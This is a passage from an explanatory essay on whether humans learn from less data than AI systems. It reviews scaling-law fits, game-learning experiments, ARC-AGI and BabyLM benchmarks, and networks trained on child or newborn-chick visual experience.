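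Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, a = 0.3392 and b = 0.2849, give an 8.5-fold saving. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 245 of the original results from a published graph and found that the original fit was poor, partly because the fitting program stopped too early. Their corrected constants reduce the saving to about sevenfold.

Fits to other data give similar answers, including those in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) for a large collection of web pages and in *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) for computer programs. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) compares its fits with a theory in which both exponents are exactly one third. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found that the Chinchilla law makes systematic errors when a model is trained on very little or very much data for its size. They raise the sum of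 the size and data terms to a further power, so that the benefit of more data depends on the size of the network. That power cancels out of the calculation above, so the formula for the saving doesn't change.

| Fit | a | b | Data saved by infinite size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.339 | 0.285 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 times |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.353 | 0.353 | 7.1 times |
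| *Scaling Laws for Code* | 0.485 | 0.298 | 5 times |
| *Neural Scaling Universality*, theoretical values | 0.333 | 0.333 | 8 times |
| Videau and colleagues, public training runs, Chinchilla law | 0.27 | 0.24 | 14 times |
| The same runs, their own law | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7 times |
| Videau and colleagues, their own training runs, Chinchilla law | 0.34 | 0.31 | 8 times |
| The same runs, their own law | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7 times |

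None of these comes close to the difference between 200 million words and tens of trillions of tokens. If a and b were equal, both would have to be about 0.06, a small fraction of the measured values, for an infinitely large model to need 100,000 times less data. Patel is right that other plausible constants would not change his conclusion.

A network the size of a real brain would reduce the data needed by less than an infinite network would. Patel guesses that leading models have about 5 trillion parameters, so the brain's 100 trillion synapses would make it 20 times larger if one synapse counts as one parameter. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, that reduces the data needed about fourfold. A synapse may well do more than a parameter, but the exact ratio hardly matters here, since no number of parameters reduces the data needed more than sevenfold.

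Patel's argument leaves out that the tenfold limit applies only to compute-optimal models. Developers often train small models on far more data than is compute-optimal, because a small model is cheaper to run. Llama 3.1 comes in several sizes, each trained on about 15 trillion tokens. With the same constants, infinite size would reduce the data needed by a factor of about 11 for the version with 405 billion parameters and about 170 for the one with 8 billion. Even after the larger reduction, the model would need hundreds of times as much text as a person. The networks in self-driving cars also have to be small, because they must fit in an onboard computer, so size could explain more of the gap in driving than in language.

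### How far the scaling laws can be trusted

A network with 100 trillion parameters would be about 6,000 times larger than the largest one in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments. Even much shorter extrapolations are unreliable. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla law's predictions get worse the further they go beyond the computing budgets used to fit it. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) looked for alternative constants that matched four published sets of training runs at least as well as the standard fit. At 300 times the largest budget, the alternatives' estimates of the computation needed to reach the same error differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

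The choice of formula matters even more for a network with infinite parameters. *Predictable Scale* (2025) proposes a law in which the benefit of extra data changes with the size of the network. The law fits the paper's own training runs well, but with infinite parameters it gives an error close to zero after a single token of training. No network could learn English from one word, so the formula must fail somewhere before that limit. The Chinchilla law gives a more sensible answer, but neither answer is a measurement, since both come from extending a curve far past the data.

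Results from networks that are too large for their data don't favour the size explanation. Besiroglu and colleagues left the five runs with the fewest tokens per parameter out of their main fit because their errors were up to 70 per cent above those of models with similar budgets. The cause is unclear and may have been poor training settings, but these oversized networks did not do better than the law predicts.

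All these fits describe much the same kind of learner, a network trained by gradient descent to predict text. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studies a somewhat different kind, which fills in missing words throughout a passage instead of predicting the next one. Its exponents are similar to those of ordinary language models, but its best balance of model size and data uses 2.2 to 6.7 times more data than under the Chinchilla law. A better learner might therefore have the same exponents and a smaller B. With Besiroglu and colleagues' value of b, a B about 67 times smaller would reduce the data needed by 100,000 times. Patel's conclusion that people are on "a different scaling curve" would then be true, but we couldn't tell from the curve alone whether the difference came from a better algorithm, a better prior or better data.

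It is also hard to place people on any of these curves. By the corrected Chinchilla law, an infinitely large network trained on 200 million words would predict text only about as well as a compute-optimal model with 70 million parameters, the smallest size that Hoffmann and colleagues trained. People reason far better than such a model, but they are worse than modern language models at predicting the next word, which is all that L measures. Nobody knows what value of L a network would need to understand as much as a person does.

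Supporters of the size explanation reply that companies and animals face different limits. A company can buy more text, so it balances data against parameters to save computation. An animal has only one lifetime of experience, but it can grow more synapses if it can find enough food. Evolution may therefore have produced an enormous network that trains on very little data. Gwern Branwen also proposes that such a network has to learn in unusually large steps. If he is right, existing scaling laws don't test the idea, because developers fitted them to networks trained in the ordinary way.

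How much data the brain gets depends on which inputs are counted. An adult's 200 million words amount to fewer than three tokens per million synapses, whereas Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. But if the optic nerves deliver 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits by the age of 12, the brain receives 24 bits per synapse from sight alone. Chinchilla's 20 tokens, at about 4 bits each, amount to 80 bits per parameter. If visual input is counted, the brain is not especially short of data for its size, and there is much less of a gap for a special algorithm to explain.

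## Experiments that give people and machines the same new task

People can always disagree about what to count in a lifetime total of data. Some researchers avoid part of this problem by giving people and programs the same unfamiliar task and measuring how much practice each needs. They can also remove something people normally bring to the task, or build it into a program, and see how much the gap in practice changes.

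### Learning a character from one example

The best-known early test of this kind used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum released it in 2015. In the main task, a person or program sees one drawing of an unfamiliar character and has to find another person's drawing of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. The other tasks are drawing new examples of a character, splitting a character into its parts and inventing new characters.

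Their program treats a character as instructions for a pen, which specify the strokes to make and how they join. From a few alphabets it learns which strokes and joins are common. When it is given a new character, it searches for instructions that could plausibly have produced the drawing. To judge whether a second drawing shows the same character, it estimates how likely those instructions would be to produce that drawing, given normal variation in handwriting. The program matched people's performance and the neural networks did not, but it had a large advantage over them because its designers had supplied both the idea of a stroke and recordings of people's pen movements.

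Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019), in *The Omniglot challenge*, reported that neural networks had made notable progress in recognising characters from one example, although researchers had switched to easier versions of the task. They found less progress on the other four tasks and concluded that machines were still far from learning characters as people do. A person who has learned a character can do all five tasks, but a network can become good at recognition without being able to draw anything.

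### Taking away what players already know

If people learn quickly because of what they already know, they should learn more slowly when that knowledge stops being useful. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* by changing a game's appearance but not its structure.

The researchers began with a small game in which a robot climbs ladders to reach a princess. Forty people finished it in just under a minute, with about 3,000 key inputs. The researchers then repainted everything with meaningless textures, and another forty people took about two minutes and 6,500 inputs. A curiosity-driven artificial agent, which earned extra reward for reaching situations it could not yet predict, needed about 4 million inputs for either version. Simpler agents never finished, because the game gave no reward until the end.

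The main experiment used a larger game, in which the player has to fetch a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. The researchers recruited 120 people online for each version and told them nothing about the goal. The table gives the averages.

| What the researchers changed | Minutes to finish | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
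| Plain blocks replace the pictures of objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Background texture hides which surfaces can be walked on or climbed | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Pictures mislead, such as coins for the enemy | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Background texture, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues masked together | 20 | 40 |

Rotating the game so that gravity pulled the player sideways raised the time to about 3 minutes, and so did reversing the arrow keys.

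People lost less time when they couldn't recognise a key than when they couldn't tell which parts of the screen were objects. They seem to rely most on two very general expectations, that anything distinct is worth visiting and that things that look alike behave alike. Babies appear to acquire both early. Dubey and colleagues cite studies in which two-month-olds had a basic notion of objects and babies of three to five months grouped things by similarity, whereas quick recognition of particular objects came at around 18 to 24 months. The abilities that develop earlier were roughly the ones that mattered more in the game, though one game is weak evidence for a link with child development.

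To check whether masking the cues made the game harder for any learner, the researchers gave the curiosity-driven agent similar versions of the small game. Hiding the meaning of objects, the objects themselves or the usable surfaces made no significant difference to the agent, but it took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike. The agent used a convolutional network, which applies the same pattern detectors across the whole image and so has a built-in bias toward visual similarity.

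The control is imperfect, because the agent was too weak to finish the larger game that people played, and its results come only from five successful runs. The human figure of 20 minutes probably understates the effect of masking. So many players gave up on that version that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. Many participants said they could solve the game only by memorising it.

People without their visual priors still needed far fewer inputs than the agent, so the results don't justify some commentators' inference that the human learning algorithm is nothing special without priors. At about 3,000 inputs a minute, a player who finishes in 20 minutes has made some 60,000 inputs, while the agent needed 4 million in a smaller game. Visual knowledge made people about eleven times faster, but a gap of at least 65 times remains without it. Other priors could explain some of that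 gap, since the players still knew that objects fall and that the left arrow key moves the character left. When the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, they found the game extremely hard themselves, despite having played an earlier version hundreds of times. A better agent would also narrow the gap.

A strong prior can also mislead. In another small game, the researchers hid rewards in empty space and placed a princess in plain view. All 30 people went straight to the princess, which ended the game, and an agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

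### Building the prior into a program

The opposite experiment gives a program some of the knowledge that people have. In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) built a game-playing agent called EMPA and compared it with 300 people on 90 simple video games. Twenty people played each game. Every object appeared as a plain coloured square, and the colours varied between players, so players got no hints from the pictures. People still learned most games within 1,000 actions. This fits Dubey's finding that knowing what objects are called matters less than being able to tell them apart.

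EMPA describes a game in a small programming language with three parts: what kinds of object there are and how they move, what happens when two kinds touch, and what counts as winning or losing. It then repeats a cycle:

1. It compares possible descriptions of the game with what it has seen so far, and uses Bayes' rule to find the most probable one.
2. It looks for pairs of object types that it has not yet seen touch, and makes bringing them together a goal.
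3. It simulates sequences of actions with its best description, breaking distant goals into nearer ones.
4. It acts, observes the result and updates the probabilities.

The researchers measured learning efficiency by multiplying the share of levels completed by the number of levels completed per action. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games, and it was more efficient than people on roughly two-thirds of the games. Double DQN, an improved version of the network that struggled with Frostbite, was over 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and over 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In one game, people and EMPA won every level within 500 actions, while Double DQN took 100,000 actions to win four levels and never won the fifth in a million. People and EMPA also touched deadly objects a handful of times before avoiding them, while Double DQN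 touched them hundreds or thousands of times.

Most of EMPA's advantage seems to come from its prior. With ten kinds of object, its language can describe more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ games. That is about 2¹²⁵, so the answers to 125 well-chosen yes-or-no questions would be enough to pick out one game. EMPA treats all these games as equally likely at the start and updates with Bayes' rule, which dates from the eighteenth century. The prior helps by ruling out every game that the language can't describe, such as those in which objects affect each other from a distance.

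The result is also limited because the researchers wrote all 90 games in the same language that EMPA uses to describe them. EMPA received a list of objects and their positions instead of an image, so it didn't have to learn to see objects. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach would work in environments that match EMPA's built-in hypotheses less closely.

EMPA's success also depended on how it explored and planned. When the researchers kept its description language but made it explore at random, it failed on many games, about as often as Double DQN. It also won fewer games when they removed parts of the planner. People's speed may therefore depend on curiosity about what unfamiliar things do, and on planning, as well as on knowledge of objects. These are hard to separate in EMPA, because its exploration would have no target without objects.

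EMPA shows that a program can learn some games at human speed without an undiscovered learning rule if it has suitable knowledge and explores sensibly. The researchers leave open whether a machine could acquire that knowledge from experience, and where people get it. EMPA is not a neural network, so it doesn't show that gradient descent would learn as quickly from the same starting point.

### Two hours of Atari

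Other researchers have tried to make networks that start from random weights learn faster, without building in knowledge of objects or goals. They usually test these networks on Atari 100k, which allows an agent 100,000 actions in each game. Each action lasts four frames, so the agent gets 400,000 frames, or about two hours of play. The Deep Q-Network had 500 times as much for Frostbite.

*EfficientZero V2* (2024) describes one of the strongest systems on this test. The system learns a compressed world model of the game and uses it to simulate a few promising actions before each move. As the model improves, the system also recalculates what it should have done in past situations.

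Researchers convert scores in different games to a common scale, on which 0 is the score from random play and 1 is the score of a human tester. EfficientZero V2 has a median of 1.29, so it beat the tester in more than half the games. Its mean is higher, at 2.43, because of a few very high scores.

The system still scores below the human tester in many games that require exploration, especially long ones where points are rare. Similarly, masking visual cues hurt Dubey's players because they no longer knew where to explore. A learner that tries actions at random soon finds out which ones help when points are frequent, but it may never reach a distant goal. A person who recognises a key and a door can instead plan to use the key on the door.

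In games with frequent rewards, known methods can learn from about as much play as a person gets, even without the person's knowledge of the world. This is evidence against the idea that only an undiscovered algorithm could learn so quickly. The evidence is limited because researchers have spent years adjusting their designs on these same Atari games, and the systems now include some of what they learned.

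### Imagined practice

The two-hour figure includes only real play. EfficientZero V2 also learns from simulated moves and from studying old moves repeatedly, and researchers disagree about whether these should count as data.

Knoche counts only real experience when judging sample efficiency. He thinks the brain probably also learns a world model and uses imagined outcomes to learn more from each real event. By his measure, a system that does the same is sample-efficient, however much computation it needs.

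Byrnes objects that this makes the comparison with people misleading. AlphaZero learned board games by playing about 40 million games against itself. Suppose a later version needed only 100 games with a real simulator to learn the rules, and simulated the rest internally. Byrnes would still consider the 40 million games essential to understanding how it learns. A person who replays a memory or imagines a chess game is mostly not attending to anything else, so imagined practice replaces sensory experience. The hours in a day therefore limit a person's total of real and imagined experience, while a computer can add millions of simulated games to a few real ones.

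A possible reply is that the brain runs simulations unconsciously and much faster than real time. Byrnes finds this implausible on the scale needed. Recordings from rats give some support to a modest version of the idea, since sequences of brain activity from a run through a maze recur several times faster than the run itself. But nobody has shown that people get anything like the ratio of imagined to real practice that these systems use.

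Whether to count imagined practice depends on the purpose. A developer of household robots cares about real experience, because each real mistake takes time and may break something. Anyone who wants to know whether the brain learns in the same way as EfficientZero V2 has to count imagined practice as well. The system matches people in many games if only real experience counts, but it may still be far behind if imagined practice counts too.

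### Visual priors in grid puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019 to test learning from a few examples without help from specialised knowledge. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, says that no prior knowledge helps with these puzzles except basic ideas about objects and geometry.

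Those basic ideas help a great deal. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2025) trained a small network on the puzzles as pictures. Language models usually receive a grid as a string of symbols, in which a cell and the one below it may be far apart. The researchers made the network keep track of rows and columns and handle small patches of the picture together. They also moved and enlarged the grids at random during training, so that the network would learn that a pattern stays the same when its position or size changes. Together, these changes raised accuracy from 26.8 to 54.5 per cent. The network had 18 million parameters and trained only on ARC puzzles. A version with 66 million did slightly worse, apparently because it fitted its training examples too closely.

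A combination of several such networks scored 60.4 per cent, compared with a reported average of 60.2 per cent for people. The best human result was 98 per cent. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, the networks scored 11.1 per cent.

People immediately see the grid as a picture, so part of their advantage on ARC may come from vision rather than better reasoning about new rules. The network did not match human sample efficiency, however. Hu and colleagues trained it on about 400,000 pairs of grids, most of which a program generated as extra examples of the original 400 training puzzles. They also trained it for about 70 seconds on each new puzzle, using flipped, rotated and recoloured copies of the examples. People can solve many of the puzzles without such practice.

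### Scoring efficiency in ARC-AGI-3

The newest version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces static puzzles with small games on a 64 × 64 grid. The player gets no instructions and must discover the controls, the rules and the goal. To make past experience less useful, the designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and resemblances to existing games. They kept what they regard as the core of human knowledge: objects, simple geometry, basic physics and the idea that some things pursue goals.

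Ten members of the public tried each game. The foundation's statement that people can solve every game means that at least two of the ten finished each one, not that a typical person could finish them all. For each level, the designers rank the people who completed it from fewest actions to most and take the middle one as the human baseline, h. With an even number of finishers they take the slower of the middle two, such as the third of four. At the March 2026 launch, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains, the baseline was the second-best of ten, which was a harder target. If an AI system needs a actions, its score for the level is:

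level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 115 per cent

A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, and an unfinished level scores zero. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that squaring heavily penalises aimless exploration. A system can therefore score very low because it solves the early levels slowly or because it solves nothing.

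*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) treats this action efficiency as learning efficiency. The ARC-AGI-3 score counts only actions that affect the game. It excludes reasoning and imagined moves, which is consistent with Knoche's position in the dispute about imagined practice. It also excludes experience from before the first move, whether a person's childhood or a model's pretraining.

The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two very different scores for the same model:

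| Harness | What carries over between actions | Astra's score | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes that the model chooses to keep | 62.7 per cent | $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter | The model's earlier reasoning, with summaries when it gets too long | 99.9 per cent | $19,000 |

The choice of harness, the software that connects a model to a test, had already caused an argument in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol kept its reasoning and summarised older material. It scored 38.3 per cent, which The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares with an official score of 7.8 per cent. That would be nearly a fivefold increase, rather than the threefold one in OpenAI's title, so the figures may come from different sets of games. Chollet replied that settings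 are fair if they are available to every customer, nobody developed them for this test, and the report makes them clear.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the two models used different harnesses. Astra still scored 96.7 per cent in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none. The standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies. The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because a person remembers more than a few notes from one move to the next.

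By either score, a leading model can now learn unfamiliar games of this kind from little experience. ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. It attributes much of this to the model turning each game into a compact set of logical rules, written in a shorthand that the model devised. EMPA learned in a similar way, but its designers had to supply the language for the rules. *Schema* (2026) applies a related idea to the 25 public games, using an agent that learns a game by writing a program to describe it.

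These results fit the earlier-experience explanation, which predicts that a network with enough pretraining will learn new tasks as quickly as people do. They don't show that the pretraining had to be so large, or that a model could reach the same starting point with only as much data as a person gets.

Familiarity with the format may also have helped, and there is good evidence of this for the older puzzles. During a test on ARC-AGI-2, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct colour for each number in the grids, though its instructions mentioned neither the colours nor ARC. ARC-AGI-3 relies on private games that differ from the public ones, but developers can still train models on games of the same general type.

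Opus 5 and Astra came out after the format was public. Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, his private set of interactive puzzles, and found a much smaller improvement over Opus 4.8 than ARC-AGI-3 had shown. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules before its first move. In another game, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored lower than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar puzzles, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

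## Neural networks trained on a child's or a newborn animal's experience

The most direct way to test the missing-ingredient claim is to give an ordinary neural network roughly the same experience as a child or a young animal and see what it learns. This keeps the data about the same and changes the learner. If the network acquires one of the child's abilities, that ability can be learned from that much data without an undiscovered algorithm. A failure is harder to interpret, because the network may need a better learning rule, but it may also lack inborn structure, have too few connections, or have received a poor copy of the child's experience.

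A small dataset also reveals more about the learner than a large one. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) points out that when a model is trained on only as much language as a child receives, its architecture, training method and starting weights largely determine what it learns.

### The BabyLM challenge

BabyLM is a yearly competition, started in 2023, in which researchers train language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder track. The word limits are based on the assumption that children encounter 2 to 7 million words a year, according to *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023). At that rate, a child would hear 10 million words in about one and a half to five years, and 100 million in at least 14 years.

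The organisers supply a collection of text, though entrants can use their own. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) lists the collection's main parts as 28 million words of conversation with children, 26 million of children's stories, 22 million of film subtitles and 15 million from an encyclopedia in simple English. Since 2025, the rules have also limited networks to about ten passes over their text.

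The main grammar test, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50 per cent. Most of the scores below come from *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026). The 2026 scores come from a May leaderboard in *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) and a September leaderboard in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026).

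| Learner | Words of text | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| MiniBERTa, an ordinary small model | 1 million | 59 per cent |
| MiniBERTa | 10 million | 73 per cent |
| MiniBERTa | 100 million | 80 per cent |
| ELC-BERT, 2023 winner | 10 million | 80 per cent |
| GPT-BERT, 2024 winner | 100 million | 86 per cent |
| Simple Diffusion, a 2025 winner | 100 million | 77 per cent |
| Best English score by May 2026 | 100 million | 81 per cent |
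| Best of ten leading entries, September 2026 | 10 million | 73 per cent |
| One adult, on average | | Nearly 90 per cent |
| Twenty adults, answers combined | | 96 per cent |

The best networks come fairly close to an individual adult. Children seem to reach an adult level by age five, after about 50 million words, according to studies that Bazin and colleagues cite. The networks trained on 100 million words therefore had about twice as much language and still did slightly worse.

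Scores were lower after the organisers limited repeated passes. The limit probably explains part of the drop, since Choshen and colleagues say that more computation was associated with better results in 2024. The systems also differed in their designs and texts, so the table can't show how much the limit lowered the scores.

More training text adds surprisingly little to scores on BLiMP. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entrants scored about as well on it as a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on trillions of tokens. But they fell well short of both Llama and people on GLUE, a set of tests of language understanding that includes answering questions about a passage. On EWoK, which tests basic knowledge of the world, they scored within a few points of chance.

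### What improved the scores

Adults tend to use simpler sentences with younger children, so many entrants have presented training data in a planned order, usually from easy to hard. This approach, called curriculum learning, has been the most popular in the competition but has helped little. Entrants have ordered text by sentence length, variety of vocabulary and grammatical complexity, and Bazin and colleagues report no consistent benefit. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) mentions one method that brought a significant improvement in the first competition.

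Curricula work better when the network's own progress determines the order. Charpentier and colleagues describe systems that choose the examples with the greatest effect on the network's predictions, or the ones it is most uncertain about. Even in these systems, the benefit came from grouping similarly influential examples, not from moving from easy to hard. What people find difficult may be a poor guide to which examples a network should see next. A network that goes through the same text ten times can also learn on a later pass from examples that came too early on the first.

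The kind of training text matters less than one might expect. Two small GPT-2 models, one trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children and the other on the same amount of Wikipedia, both scored 61 per cent on the grammar test BLiMP. On a harder grammar test, training on 10 million words from a mixed collection with more speech led to a score of 65 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues argue that if networks learned as children do, conversation with children should help them more consistently. But transcripts leave out pointing, tone of voice and the objects in view, so these results don't show how much such conversation helps a child.

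Most of the gains have come from changes to the architecture or the training task. GPT-BERT learns both to predict the next word and to fill in missing words from the text on either side. A 2025 system whose training focused on the missing words it predicted least accurately scored 58.3 on a combined set of language tests in the 10-million-word track, one point above the best baseline. In the 100-million-word track, none of the 2025 entrants beat the best GPT-BERT baseline, which was based on the previous year's winner. Four years of competition have produced useful improvements but no new learning rule that closes the gap.

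Some of the 2026 entrants also get help from much larger models. *Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) used a large language model to summarise and translate the English training text. Together with a larger network and a switch to reading text letter by letter, this raised its score by 11 points and put it first in the multilingual track when it was submitted. The budget counts the words that the larger model writes, but not the trillions of words that it learned from. This makes the result weaker evidence about what a network can learn from a child's data alone, although help from a teacher isn't unfair in itself, since parents also pass on what they learned from many years of experience.

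In the 10-million-word track, the leading entry on 8 September came from Zhejiang University's Qiushi Engine, an AI system that carries out research projects. It scored 42.25 overall, and the best entry from another team scored 41.80. Yang and colleagues, who belong to the Qiushi team, reported these figures. The overall score combines accuracy with how closely a model's behaviour resembles people's, so it is not the percentage of correct answers.

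### What the grammar tests leave out

BLiMP covers common constructions, and a network can do well on it while failing at rarer ones that children master. For example, to turn "The boy who is smiling can swim" into a question, an English speaker moves "can" to the front, although "is" comes earlier. A learner who always moved the first auxiliary verb would produce "Is the boy who smiling can swim?" Children seldom make this mistake, although they rarely hear sentences that show the simpler rule is wrong. Linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky take this as evidence for inborn knowledge of grammar.

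GPT-2 models trained on 10 to 50 million words hardly beat chance at forming such questions, and more text within that range didn't help. Networks trained on 9.6 million words of conversation with children also failed to follow the rule that English speakers use. Bazin and colleagues conclude that language models have not refuted Chomsky's argument, since the models that do well on grammar tests needed far more text than any child hears. They add that these failures don't prove him right, because a different network might succeed.

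BLiMP also doesn't test what a model can do with language. In the September 2026 results from Yang and colleagues, the ten leading entries in the 10-million-word track scored 17 to 29 per cent on a test of working out where an object is after a series of moves. The 2025 version of this test gave five possible answers, so guessing would score 20 per cent. On a test of everyday physical actions, the same entries scored 36 to 41 per cent, where guessing would score 37.5. Another test covers the unspoken rules of conversation, such as being relevant and giving enough information. Models trained on 100 million words do better on it than models trained on less, but Charpentier and colleagues report that they still score well below children.

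Networks trained on 100 million words aren't reliable at in-context learning, which means picking up a task from examples in their input. This is their most important failure for the missing-ingredient claim. When Charpentier and colleagues tried to replace extra training with instructions and examples in the prompt, the small models couldn't use them. The researchers cite work in which the internal circuits for in-context learning appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Present methods seem to need much more text than a child's amount to produce this ability.

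### Video from a child's point of view

Children learn about moving objects by seeing them rather than reading about them, so a fairer experiment would include what children see. BabyLM had a track for networks trained on captioned pictures as well as text, but no entrant beat the organisers' baselines, and in 2026 the organisers merged the track with the others. Supplying the pictures as the output of another network may have held the entrants back. The photographs also bear little resemblance to what a child sees.

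Some researchers have used video from cameras mounted on children's heads instead. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) describes two large collections. SAYCam contains about 400 hours of video from three children, and BabyView has grown to 863 hours from 31 children aged 6 to 30 months. By comparison, LeCun estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours.

In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Wai Keen Vong, Brenden Lake and colleagues trained a neural network on 61 hours of video from one SAYCam child, recorded between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The video covers about 1 per cent of the child's waking time in those months. One part of the network turned each video frame into a list of numbers, and another did the same for what people nearby were saying. Training made the two lists more alike when the frame and the words came from the same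 moment, and less alike when they didn't.

To test the system, the researchers gave it a word such as "ball" and four frames from the child's video, only one of which showed a ball. It chose the right frame about 62 per cent of the time across 22 categories, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. CLIP, a much larger system trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet, scored about 67 per cent on the same frames.

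The system was less accurate on objects it had never seen, scoring about 35 per cent on clean photographs of new examples, again with four choices. A toddler who knows the word "ball" can usually recognise one in a picture book, and many two-year-olds can say several hundred words. The experiment shows that a network can connect some common nouns with things from very little experience, without built-in knowledge of words or objects, but not that it learns them as well as a child does.

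Emin Orhan and Lake studied vision without words in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (2024). They trained networks on about 200 hours of unlabelled video from one child and tested how well the networks' descriptions of images worked for recognising objects and scenes. On average, the best networks reached about 70 per cent of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Other networks, trained to complete partly hidden images, could fill in an object's rough outline and colour but not its finer details. Orhan and Lake found similar results with video from two other children.

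The first BabyView experiments, on an early release of 493 hours, also found that networks improved with more video but still did worse than networks trained on carefully chosen photographs. A shortage of data may explain part of the gap. Even the full BabyView collection amounts to only about 5 per cent of the hours a four-year-old has been awake, and no single child contributed more than a small fraction of a childhood. The experiments therefore provide better evidence of what a network can learn than of what it can't.

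### Newborn chicks

Researchers can control nearly everything a newborn chick sees, which they can't do with a child. *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) explains that chicks can walk on their first day and need no parents, so a laboratory can raise them in a bare chamber from hatching. Justin Wood and colleagues raised chicks with a single virtual object, shown on a screen from a limited range of angles. Chicks try to stay close to the first conspicuous thing they see. When the researchers later showed that object from new angles on one screen and a different object on another, the chicks tended to approach the familiar one.

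The 2021 paper contrasts this with machine learning systems, which it says typically need thousands to millions of labelled images to recognise objects. In *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (2021), Wood's laboratory then tested whether this contrast was fair. The researchers built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine and recorded what a simulated chick would see as it moved around. They used these images to train convolutional networks, which detect the same local patterns everywhere in an image. The networks learned to recognise the object from new angles, as the chicks had.

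*Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (2023) repeated the comparison with vision transformers, which have less built-in knowledge of how images are organised. The networks learned without labels, by being trained to give similar descriptions to images that came close together in time. This works because images a moment apart usually show the same object from slightly different angles. The transformers also solved the chicks' recognition task, and Wood and colleagues concluded that these networks did not need more data than the chicks.

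The networks still had one advantage over the chicks. To find out what a network had learned, the researchers trained a simple classifier on its output, using labelled pictures of the objects. A chick gets no labels and has to work out for itself which object to approach. The task is also very narrow, since it only involves telling a few objects apart. Other experiments have found that chicks can separate an object from its background and remember one that has gone out of sight. A network's success at recognition doesn't show that it could do these things.

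Inborn abilities are a weaker objection here. Newly hatched chicks have some inborn preferences, such as for things that move like animals, and their brains may be ready to recognise objects. But Wood's laboratory also found that chicks need to see objects move smoothly to recognise them from new angles, so at least part of the ability comes from experience. Chicks may still use inborn structure for this task, but a vision transformer with no chick-like wiring can learn it from the same cue, using only the data available in their chamber.

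### How fair the comparison is

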